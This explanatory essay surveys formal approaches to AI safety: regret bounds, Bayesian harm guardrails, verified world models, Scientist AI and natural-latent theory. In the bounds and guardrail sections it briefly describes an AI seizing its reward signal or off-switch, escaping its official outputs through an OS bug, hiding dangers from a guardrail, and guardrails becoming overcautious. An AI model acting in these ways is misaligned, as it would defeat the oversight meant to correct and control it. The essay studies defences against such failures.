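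A learner can also protect itself by refusing to act when its hypotheses disagree. In 2021, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed a program that imitates a person with this safeguard. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it, and otherwise asks the person what to do. If three leading hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the program won't take that action on its own. As long as one of the leading hypotheses is true, the others can't make the program do something the person would never do. Kosoy's agent has similar protection because it defers to the adviser on any move that, under some surviving hypothesis, the adviser would never make.

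The protection fails if the learner has already dropped the true hypothesis. If malign hypotheses had 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the true one, the learner would have to keep hypotheses with a probability of less than one in a thousand trillion, and might have to ask for help for an impractically long time while it ruled out the others. But the designer can choose between more requests for help and more risk without reading any hypothesis.

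### Harm outside the written loss

A bound limits only the quantity in its formula. If that quantity is the reward an agent receives, the agent can achieve very low regret by taking control of its reward signal. Kosoy counts this as an unsolved problem in her agenda. People care about things they don't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria, whereas standard theory defines an agent's goals in terms of its observations. Defining goals in terms of the world brings back the difficulty of finding what represents diamonds in a learned world model.

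The bounds also cover only the agent's official outputs. For example, a program meant to display text on a screen might exploit a bug in the operating system and send messages over the internet. According to Byrnes, Kosoy suggests running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so that the AI's computations can't usefully interact with the rest of the machine. This works in principle but is extremely slow.

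### Whether a proof can come before the safety work

Byrnes's main criticism concerns what people would have to know before they could prove a bound for a very capable AI. He expects an argument like Kosoy's to start from proofs that an AI will score close to the maximum on some objective and that seizing control of its own off-switch would lead to a low score, and to conclude that the AI won't seize the switch. He couldn't find a mistake in this reasoning, but he was suspicious that such a hard problem had disappeared without anyone discussing it.

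His explanation is that the proofs so far are about learners too simple to have the problem. He thinks an AI that invents new concepts has to choose what to think about, much as a player chooses moves in a game. To help someone invent a microscope, it might notice a link between lenses and an area of mathematics, decide to study that area, and set itself smaller goals. It would also learn which kinds of thinking tend to be useful. Such an AI might work out that it could learn more if no one could switch it off, and act on that conclusion while still forming its world model. To prove a good regret bound for it, someone would first have to show that it doesn't do such things, so the proof would have to deal explicitly with off-switches, deception and changes in the AI's concepts.

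Kosoy answered with another comparison to cryptography. Under its assumptions, a proof that a protocol is secure rules out every attack without having to list them. She didn't think this made the work too easy, because such proofs take a lot of effort and still leave assumptions to check. She also said Byrnes was wrong to think she had a particular class of algorithms in mind. She is specifying what an algorithm should achieve, and any algorithm that provably achieves it will do.

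Kosoy is right about the logic, since a bound on an AI's whole behaviour excludes every failure that would lower its score enough to violate the bound. Byrnes doubts that anyone can prove such a bound for an AI that plans its own thinking. The existing theorems don't resolve that doubt, because they cover only learners that use finite lists of hypotheses or linear rules, and these learners don't choose what to think about.

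Kosoy agreed with Byrnes that a capable AI would need to direct its own thinking, and said she was already trying to formalize this. In her model of *metacognitive agents*, an agent can run programs of its choice and learn from their results, just as it learns from events in the outside world. It could then learn a great deal by computation before taking a risk. To make the mathematics manageable, she suggests assuming that running most programs does no irreversible harm. This is reasonable for ordinary calculations, but Byrnes argues that some of the thinking a very capable AI would need to do is itself dangerous.

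## Harm estimates and safety proofs built on a world model

A single permitted error can be disastrous, so two proposals aim for a guarantee about harm itself. One estimates the risk of each action before an AI takes it, and the other requires a proof that the AI's behaviour will be acceptable. Both use a world model, but people must read far more of it in the second.

### The most dangerous theory that is still plausible

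In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider a *guardrail*, a program that can reject any action an AI proposes. The guardrail keeps a posterior over hypotheses, which they call theories, and each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm.

They compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the right member may lose. If it adopts the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail must also account for their posterior weights.

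Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure in a tank. The guardrail rejects any action with more than a 5% chance of bursting the tank, and it uses three theories to estimate that chance.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a burst | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is sound | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| A seal is worn | 0.25 | 2% | 0.005 |
| The tank has a hidden crack | 0.05 | 60% | 0.030 |

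The posterior average is the sum of the last column, 4.2%, so a guardrail that used it would accept the action. The cautious rule selects the theory with the largest number in the last column, the crack theory, and uses that theory's estimate of 60%. This is far above the limit, so the rule rejects the action.

### What the theorems promise

Bengio and colleagues' first theorem applies to independent data, as do the PAC-Bayes bounds. It assumes that the theories all differ, that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the true one is among them with a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, the cautious rule never underestimates the true chance of harm after some point in time. By then the true theory has the largest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product of posterior and predicted harm only if it predicts a higher chance of harm.

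Nobody can tell from the theorem when that time has come. If the crack theory had a posterior of only 1% and the sound-tank theory had 74%, multiplying each posterior by that theory's harm estimate would give 0.006 and 0.0074. The sound-tank theory would have the larger product, so the guardrail would use that theory's estimate of 1% and accept the action, even if the tank were cracked.

The second theorem allows for an AI whose actions change its own data, and it uses a different rule. The guardrail lists the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it, and then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

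$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\le\max_{\text{kept theories}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory})$$

The proof works because data from the true theory are unlikely to make that theory look very implausible. The chance that the theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the posterior never falls that low, it stays above α, so the guardrail keeps the theory.

Assuming the three tank theories started with equal priors, an α of 0.01 makes the guardrail keep the crack theory and reject the action. The bound then has a probability of about 97% of holding for as long as the plant runs. With an α of 0.1, the guardrail drops the crack theory and accepts the action, and the theorem guarantees only a probability of about 70% that the bound will hold.

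This works for three theories, but with a rich class of programs α would have to be tiny. The guardrail would then keep a huge number of theories, and any one of them could block an action. One might match all the data so far but predict that every action from tomorrow will be a disaster. Only acting could refute it, and the guardrail would block the action. Malign hypotheses could therefore stop the AI from doing anything useful, even if they couldn't get a dangerous action approved. Bengio and colleagues count overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

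### Slot machines that explode

They tested these rules on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. There were ten machines, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features added to the average payout, and each of the 1,024 possible lists was a separate theory. The agent preferred machines it expected to pay well, but any payout above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

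For comparison, one guardrail was given the true theory, which the others lacked. It prevented nearly all explosions when it allowed only a very small risk per turn, but not when it allowed 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives about a 93% chance of an explosion. A limit on the risk of a single action can therefore permit a large total risk.

The cautious rule rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The rule for independent data was also very cautious, although its assumptions were false here.

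The experiment shows how to trade reward for safety but gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule to the average at moderate settings. The theorem gives 95% confidence only when α is below about 0.00005, where the guardrail permits very little. At larger values of α, the rule still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. It usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

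A real guardrail would also have to estimate the posterior over far more than 1,024 theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to do this, but an AI that proposes actions might then learn to find the network's mistakes. They list this as an open problem too.

### Whether every theory means the same thing by harm

The guardrail uses only one number from each theory, so a theory can be a million lines of unreadable code. But the numbers must all be probabilities of the same event. If one theory's estimate is the chance that the tank bursts and another's is the chance that an alarm sounds, their maximum isn't an upper bound on either risk.

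In the bandit problem, harm meant a payout above a fixed level, and every theory used that definition. In an opaque world model of the chemical plant, someone would have to find the part that represents an injured worker, which is the same problem as finding diamonds. Designers could avoid this by including an accident log in the data and having every theory predict the next entry. All the theories would then have the same prediction target, but it would be the log entries rather than the injuries themselves.

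Bengio and colleagues discuss a case in which "harm" means that someone has been injured in one theory, and that the log records an injury in another. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the log is accurate, so data can't change the ratio between their weights. If someone tampers with the log, the new entries will favour the second theory, even though people care about harm in the first sense.

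With a small enough α, the cautious rule will very probably keep both theories until the log first fails, so it doesn't need to choose between them. If the first theory also treats tampering as a harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. This assumes that some theory on the list uses "harm" to mean injuries, and not something else that has matched the log so far. People can't easily check this for a program they can't read.

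### A proof about a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a stricter standard. Bengio is one of their co-authors, and a bound like his is among the weaker guarantees they would accept. Their approach adds three things to an AI:

- a world model, which has to cover the effects of the AI's outputs
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects mathematically
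- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

If the world is small enough, the verifier can check every situation that could arise. Suppose a warehouse has 400 squares, a delivery robot and two workers. There are 400³, or 64 million, ways to arrange them. From the starting arrangement, the verifier follows every move that the robot's program and the workers could make. If it never reaches an arrangement with the robot and a worker in the same square, it has proved that they can't collide in the model. A third worker would raise the number of arrangements to 25.6 billion. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, notes that such methods need explicit, finite models, and that the computation needed to search these models makes the methods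 impractical in open-ended settings.

The verifier proves that the robot will meet the specification if the world behaves like the model. Delgrange also uses the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mainly in one corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The robot could hit a forklift even if a proof based on that model were flawless. The specification can fail in a similar way. If it forbids only contact between the robot and a person, the robot can satisfy it while dropping a box on someone.

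Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that is safe in the model should be safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and about 90% if ε is one in ten thousand. Using the bound requires knowing ε, and the robot's experience in the main corridor is poor evidence of how often its model is wrong about the shortcut.

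They also want the system to watch for signs that the model is wrong, and to hand control to a simpler backup if it finds any. It could also require a new proof at regular intervals, since safety is easier to prove for the next hour than for the next ten years. These measures would help with errors that appear gradually, but they would not prevent a collision that is itself the first sign of an error.

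### What people would have to read

The AI that chooses the actions can be completely opaque. People don't need to read the proof either, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof of any length. But they need to trust the world model and the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues think people should be able to audit both. On their 0-to-5 scale for world models, a trained black-box simulator is at Level 1 and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at Level 3.

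Under this proposal, people therefore need to understand the AI's world model rather than how it makes decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model may be easier to understand. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is much more complicated. They expect language models to write some world models as code, but PoE-World used thousands of lines for one old video game, which suggests that such code could get very long. People wrote the rules of chess to be short, whereas a model of whether a chatbot's advice will harm someone has to cover medicine, money and many other subjects. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifying this kind of harm requires a very detailed world model, and that only experience will show whether readable world models are easier to make than readable decision rules.

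People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and very accurate. They suggest listing the things a person *might* do, without probabilities, and proving that the AI is safe whichever of them the person does. This approach is similar to Kosoy's hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified. A model for a self-driving car, for example, could allow a pedestrian to step in any direction at any moment. That model is easy to read, but a car that had to be safe against every such step could hardly drive down a busy street.

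The specification may also contain an unreadable part. One option on Dalrymple and colleagues' list is a logical formula that uses neural networks to connect human concepts with physical states. People could read a top-level rule such as "never injure a human being", but the proof would depend on whatever concept of a human being the network had learned.

### Cells, cities and other things without a rulebook

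In the best-known criticism, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs work on complete sets of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. He adds that even with complete rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

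*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, applies a similar objection to biology. The speaker estimates that one kind of proposal would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't know what much of human RNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a system that screens DNA orders, whose world model would have to relate molecular structures to disease. A list of known pathogens would be feasible, and they recommend starting with such limited tasks, but the objection would fully apply to a proof about every possible sequence.

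Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it from overstating what is known. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that people can challenge them.

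The third reply seems right, and it describes a real advantage over testing an AI and hoping the tests were representative. The second is weaker, because a dangerous AI's world model might be as opaque as anything in deep learning, so its existence wouldn't show that people could have a model they can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover everything the AI might do.

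In a comment under Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. In another comment, he wrote that a self-driving car needs formal models at every level, including the social harm that someone could cause by blocking roads with hacked cars. He wants manufacturers to provide safety certificates that a machine can check. Better mathematics would make proofs easier to produce but wouldn't supply the missing facts about cells or cities.

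Another objection is the amount of work required. Even modest guarantees about simple software take a lot of expert effort, and the speaker at FAR.AI thinks developers who accepted only verified systems couldn't compete with those who didn't. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that AI could do much of this work, and that developers could reuse a specification for each new system, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing every time.

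In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an early automated example in which a neural network learned to add numbers, a program turned what it had learned into Python code, and a verifier proved the code correct for all numbers. He calls it a toy example. It is encouraging about the effort proofs require, but addition has an exact definition and needs no model of the outside world.

### Scientist AI in 2026

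Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing a predictor called Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that the predictor would be safe. It estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world.

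A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too much higher than that of giving no answer. It uses the predictor's overall estimate rather than the estimate from the most worrying theory that is still plausible. In the tank example, it would use 4.2%, not 60%.

The main theorem is about the training process, which might by chance produce a predictor that hides dangers from the guardrail:

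$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

R is the largest fraction of the possible predictors at any given level of training error that would be dangerous before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The algebra is simple, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing a serious disaster would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in the training favours such answers. This is plausible, but they have not measured either number. They also admit it is hard to tell from a predictor's behaviour whether its training met their conditions. The plan for sorting claims from facts still lists requirements without giving a finished algorithm.

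Scientist AI's predictor can justify a probability with a chain of statements that people can read, each with its own probability. But most of its knowledge would be in a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could contain beliefs that it can't put into words. They also acknowledge that even if the predictor is fluent, its statements about harm may not refer to what people mean by harm. They propose to test this by checking whether the predictor's answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

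The theorem compares the predictor with the Bayesian posterior, not with reality. If the data don't contain enough information to recognize a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will miss it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built around the predictor.

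### Safeguarded AI turns to software

The largest public attempt to put Dalrymple's ideas into practice is a £59 million programme that he started at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. In 2025, nine teams began work on quantitative safety guarantees for such uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

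In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped choosing a team to develop specialized machine learning for the programme, because it expected ordinary AI progress to soon supply many of the same abilities. It later cancelled a second round of funding for applications such as energy grids and supply chains, but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

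The programme now focuses on tools that let groups of AI agents write mathematical models and proofs, and on using those tools for cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in total, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

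ARIA's stated reason is that AI advanced faster than it had expected, which made secure software more urgent. ARIA doesn't say that the critics were right about modelling the physical world. But their objections are weakest for software, because people wrote its rules, and the world model can be little more than a list of permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

Modeling the world outside a computer can take much more work. For one of the earlier projects, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to build mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. Experts in the field could probably check those models, because they supplied many of the concepts. The new projects may well make proofs much easier to produce, but they won't show whether people could audit a world model that a machine had learned for itself.

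## Natural latents and when two learners must share a concept

People could audit a learned world model more easily if it contained concepts they already had. John Wentworth, who argued that an unlabelled causal diagram is as hard to interpret as a neural network, also gave the main argument for expecting shared concepts. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different learners in the same world will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If he is right, an AI that nobody taught about trees will probably still have a part of its world model that stands for trees.

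Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, explain the reasoning with a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon drowns out the movement of each hair on the cat, so it makes no difference that the mouse could predict. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, and they would matter to most other animals nearby, whatever they wanted. A learner is much smaller than the world and has to ignore nearly all of it, so perhaps most learners keep similar information. Human language gives some support to this idea. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before hearing it.

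The hypothesis also implies that concepts come in fairly distinct units. A learner watching a gear could track its speed and its temperature, or only some weighted sum of the two. Wentworth expects nearly all learners to use speed and temperature. He also expects that a general learner can acquire any natural concept it lacks, much as someone who has never seen snow can learn what it is after seeing it once or twice.

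These are mostly claims about our universe and the learners in it, so evidence about them has to come from real learners, such as trained neural networks. We can use mathematics to work out when two learners *must* share a concept, which is a narrower question.

### Mediation and redundancy

A *latent variable*, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that the learner doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and David Lorell call a latent *natural* with respect to several parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

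- *Mediation*: for someone who knows the latent, the parts are independent, so learning about one part doesn't help to predict another.
- *Redundancy*: any one of the parts is enough to determine the latent.

For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, the conditions are

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

Here H(Λ | X₁) is a *conditional entropy*, the average number of bits that someone who knows X₁ still needs in order to specify Λ.

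The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Someone who measures any reasonably large pocket of the gas can work out the temperature of the rest. Once they know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one pocket are practically no help in predicting those in a distant one.

Many variables meet only one of the conditions. In a photograph of a red bicycle, any small patch of the frame shows that the bicycle is red, but lighting may also affect all the patches, in which case they aren't independent given the colour alone. Two parents' genes account for nearly everything that their children's genes have in common, but nobody can work out both parents' genes from one child. No variable meets both conditions exactly for the siblings. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the parts always agree about some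 quantity and are otherwise independent.

### A coin and two batches of flips

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The batches are the parts of the system, and the bias is the obvious latent. Given the exact bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. But redundancy fails, because each batch gives only an estimate of the bias. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the share of heads in a batch will typically differ from that by about 1.5 percentage points.

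Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch, but then mediation fails too. Suppose a learner knows only that the bias is 0.6 to the nearest tenth. If the first batch contains 640 heads, the bias is probably near the top of the range from 0.55 to 0.65, so the second batch will probably contain more than 600 heads as well. The batches are still related, even for someone who knows the rounded bias. For coins with a bias of around 0.6, the approximate figures are:

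| Latent | Chance that one batch gives the right value | Remaining correlation between the batches |
|---|---|---|
| Bias to the nearest tenth | 88% | 0.78 |
| Bias to the nearest hundredth | 25% | 0.03 |

Finer rounding improves mediation but worsens redundancy. Larger batches don't remove this tradeoff, but they allow a more precise latent. With 100,000 flips in each batch, the bias rounded to the nearest hundredth does about as well on both measures as the bias rounded to the nearest tenth does with 1,000 flips.

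### Why one latent determines another

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if a variable R can be recovered from every part of a system, then any variable M that makes the parts independent determines R.

The exact version has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose R is the colour of a bicycle, which can be recovered from either of two patches, and suppose that for some value of M the bicycle is equally likely to be red or blue. The patches are independent given M, so half the time one would indicate red and the other blue. But the patches always indicate the same colour, so M must determine the colour.

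Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and the person's concept is a natural latent for those parts. The AI uses different latents, which may be large and strange, but they account for everything that connects the two parts. The theorem implies that the AI's latents determine the person's concept, so some function translates them into it. This holds even if the AI's latents aren't natural, and they can contain a lot of other information. If they are natural too, the person's concept also determines them, and the two differ only in how they express the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

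Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would guarantee a translation. The AI could use the first part, X₁, as its latent, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. A translation is then guaranteed only if X₁ alone determines the person's concept. The AI could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine the concept too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

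Real latents meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem has a version that allows for errors:

$$H(R\mid M)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The mediation error, ε_med, is the number of bits the parts still share given M. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the largest number of bits still needed to specify R given only one of the parts.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with the two batches of 1,000 flips, in which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. R is the more common result, heads or tails, in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair, so someone who sees only the second batch lacks, on average, 0.058 bits of information about R. Given the exact bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. Someone who knows the bias therefore lacks at most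 about 0.12 bits about R. A more careful version of the proof halves this limit.

The limit gets worse as the number of parts grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, two parts of 500 rolls work better than 1,000 parts of one roll, because a single roll gives very little evidence about the die's bias.

### Condensation and the cost of answering questions

A natural latent is a single variable, but a world model contains many concepts, some of which depend on others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) applies to a whole system of latents. Demski (2025), in his review *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so putting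 the equations in one notebook tagged for both subjects saves text when a visitor asks about both.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen at random, each from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. Recording the topic takes 1 bit, and recording each word takes 1 more bit once the topic is known. The questions to be answered are what the words are.

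| How the notebooks store the information | Cost of words 1 and 2 | Cost of words 2 and 3 | Cost of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately, including its topic | 4 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| The topic once, with tags for all three words | 3 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| The topic once for words 2 and 3, and again with word 1 | 4 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits |

Two of the words together contain 3 bits of information, and all three contain 4, so the second arrangement is the only one in which the clerk never fetches more than necessary. Eisenstat calls an arrangement with this property a *perfect condensation*.

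Eisenstat proves that if two learners both have perfect condensations for the same questions, their concepts correspond in a certain sense. For any group of questions, one learner's notebooks tagged with every question in the group together determine the other learner's notebooks tagged the same way. In Kirchner's example, both learners must therefore have a notebook for the topic, tagged with all three words. Eisenstat also proves a version for imperfect condensations, in which some information may have leaked into neighbouring notebooks.

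Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A Summary of Condensation* that the theorem about two learners with natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. A natural latent corresponds to one notebook with all the tags, plus a notebook for each part that contains what is unique to that part. Condensation also requires something much like redundancy. In a perfect condensation, the answer to any one question determines everything in the notebooks with a tag for that question. This holds for Kirchner's words because each belongs to only one topic. If "bat" could appear under both animals and sports equipment, one word wouldn't always reveal the topic.

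Condensation requires more of the AI than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does. Both learners must organize what they know efficiently, and accurate predictions don't ensure this. Gillen and Chiang consider 36 points that form four clusters, arranged in two groups. One model has a separate latent for the centre of each group and each cluster. Another uses a neural network to turn one long list of random numbers into all 36 points, so retrieving any one point requires the whole list. The second model may still predict the points just as well, and Bayes' rule gives the first no extra weight for being better organized.

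### Where condensation fails

Some information has no perfect condensation. The simplest example is probably two fair coin flips and a record of whether they match. Each of the three facts contains 1 bit, and any two contain 2 bits. If reading one fact takes only 1 bit and reading any two takes only 2, no two facts can share a notebook. Reading all three then takes 3 bits, but they contain only 2 bits of information because any two determine the third. The same example caused a similar problem for Ruthenis's plan to find concepts by compression.

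Demski gives other reasons for caution. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once. If they asked only one at a time, and storage were unlimited, the best plan would be to write out each answer separately, and no shared concepts would appear. The theory also leaves out the time needed to work out an answer from the notebooks.

In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat tries to relax the requirement that a single answer determine every concept behind it. He imagines a set of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of rolling two of them. A single sum doesn't reveal how a die is biased, but enough sums do. If two learners each have a good condensation of these sums, and the latents in each are well separated, Eisenstat says their latents should match one to one. Without the separation, each of one learner's latents is still determined by a small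 group of the other's. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* (2026) tries to connect these looser conditions with the original costs.

The looser theory still doesn't fit a picture of a tree well. A learner might have one latent for the tree's overall shape and smaller ones for its branches. The theory works best when people can recover the overall shape without the details of any one branch, but a tree's shape consists largely of its branches. Eisenstat suspects that the colours at different points in many visual scenes won't meet even his looser conditions, and he would like examples less artificial than the dice.

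His 2025 paper also gives no method for finding a good condensation. Kirchner devised a rough method and calculated costs for features of small language models, but didn't test whether two networks with low costs share the same concepts, which is what the theorem is about.

### Objections that newer proofs have answered

When Chan and colleagues reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, many of the results were only sketches. One early theorem described which information survives after infinitely many steps along a chain of variables, where each variable depends only on the one before, like a message passed from person to person. Chan and colleagues objected that useful concepts apply at moderate distances. Someone standing a few feet from a gear can see how fast it is turning, but in another galaxy noise has wiped out all information about its speed.

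Wentworth and Lorell's paper largely answers this objection. It has complete proofs, applies to as few as two parts at any distance, and quantifies the errors.

Chan and colleagues also complained that the theory described all the shared information without dividing it into separate concepts. Condensation partly answers this by giving each latent its own place according to the questions it helps answer. But it doesn't prove that the real world's information separates cleanly, as the problem with trees and branches shows.

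They disputed Wentworth's claim to have essentially proved that, for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything about the system that is relevant far away. The theorems didn't address how short the summary would be. Wentworth later agreed that he had claimed too much.

### Objections that still stand

These theorems depend on how people divide the world into parts. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles on a line, which are either both to the left of a certain point or both to the right. If the parts are the two positions, each one reveals which side the particles are on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so that information is no longer redundant. Both descriptions are legitimate, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

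Wentworth and Lorell handle this by assuming that the two learners can agree on how to divide their observations. That is reasonable for two regions of space or two periods of time, but less obviously so for a conversation or a company. Condensation similarly requires the learners to share a list of questions, and Demski notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame.

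The learners must also make the same predictions about the parts. Suppose a person believes that both batches of flips came from one coin, but an AI knows that someone swapped the coin between batches. In the AI's model, the batches are independent, so no latent connects them. The person's concept of "the bias of the coin" has no counterpart in that model, and the theorem doesn't imply that it should. An AI much more capable than people would often make different predictions from theirs, and those are the cases where people would most want a translation.

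Even when all the conditions hold, the translation may be impractical to find. The theorems cover how much information a variable contains, but not how a learner stores it. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a *one-way permutation*, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version of a message determines the original, so the two are equivalent under the theorems, but nobody can recover the message in practice. This case is extreme, since a learner must be able to decode a concept to use it and so probably wouldn't scramble it so thoroughly. But a code that is convenient for a learner could still be very hard for people to recognize among billions of numbers. Chan and colleagues mention a kind of information theory that accounts for limits on computation, which might eventually help. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't use it,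 and they accept that people would still have to work hard to match words to latents.

Nobody has proved that learners will form natural latents, either. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument that they will, not a theorem about any particular prior or training method. A natural latent contains the least information that can make the parts independent, so a learner with little room to carry information from one part of its model to another would benefit from using it. This seems plausible for many learners.

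Measuring errors in bits is also a problem for safety, because rare events contribute very little to an average. If an injury occurs on one day in a thousand, a variable that records whether it happened contains only about 0.011 bits a day. The 0.12 bits of error in the coin example is enough to lose this variable entirely. Two learners could therefore have nearly equivalent concepts, as measured by the theorem, even if one never registered an injury.

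### Diamonds, friendship and harm

The theory is most encouraging for concepts like "diamond". Either half of a diamond shows that the whole is a lattice of carbon atoms. The lattice also explains most of what the halves have in common, including their hardness and how they bend light. An AI that predicted the behaviour of crystals well would have to represent this information somehow, even if it had never encountered the word "diamond". This agrees with Kehrenberg's guess that most learners would have a concept of diamond, though it doesn't give the function he needed to find diamonds in a world model.

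"Friendship" is harder because there is no obvious way to divide a friendship into parts. Each person's messages might reveal that the two are friends. But one may value the friendship much more than the other, and friendships can be hard to distinguish from other relationships, such as those between colleagues or neighbours. Several slightly different concepts might predict people's behaviour about equally well. Chan and colleagues mention Charlie Steiner's suggestion that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful in alignment. An AI might then have a concept that matches people's use of "friend" in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones.

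"Harm" depends on human values as well as physical facts. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, but only the attacker's counts as harm, because the surgeon's patient consented and expects to benefit. An observer can detect an injury from two parts of the body without learning whether anyone wanted it.

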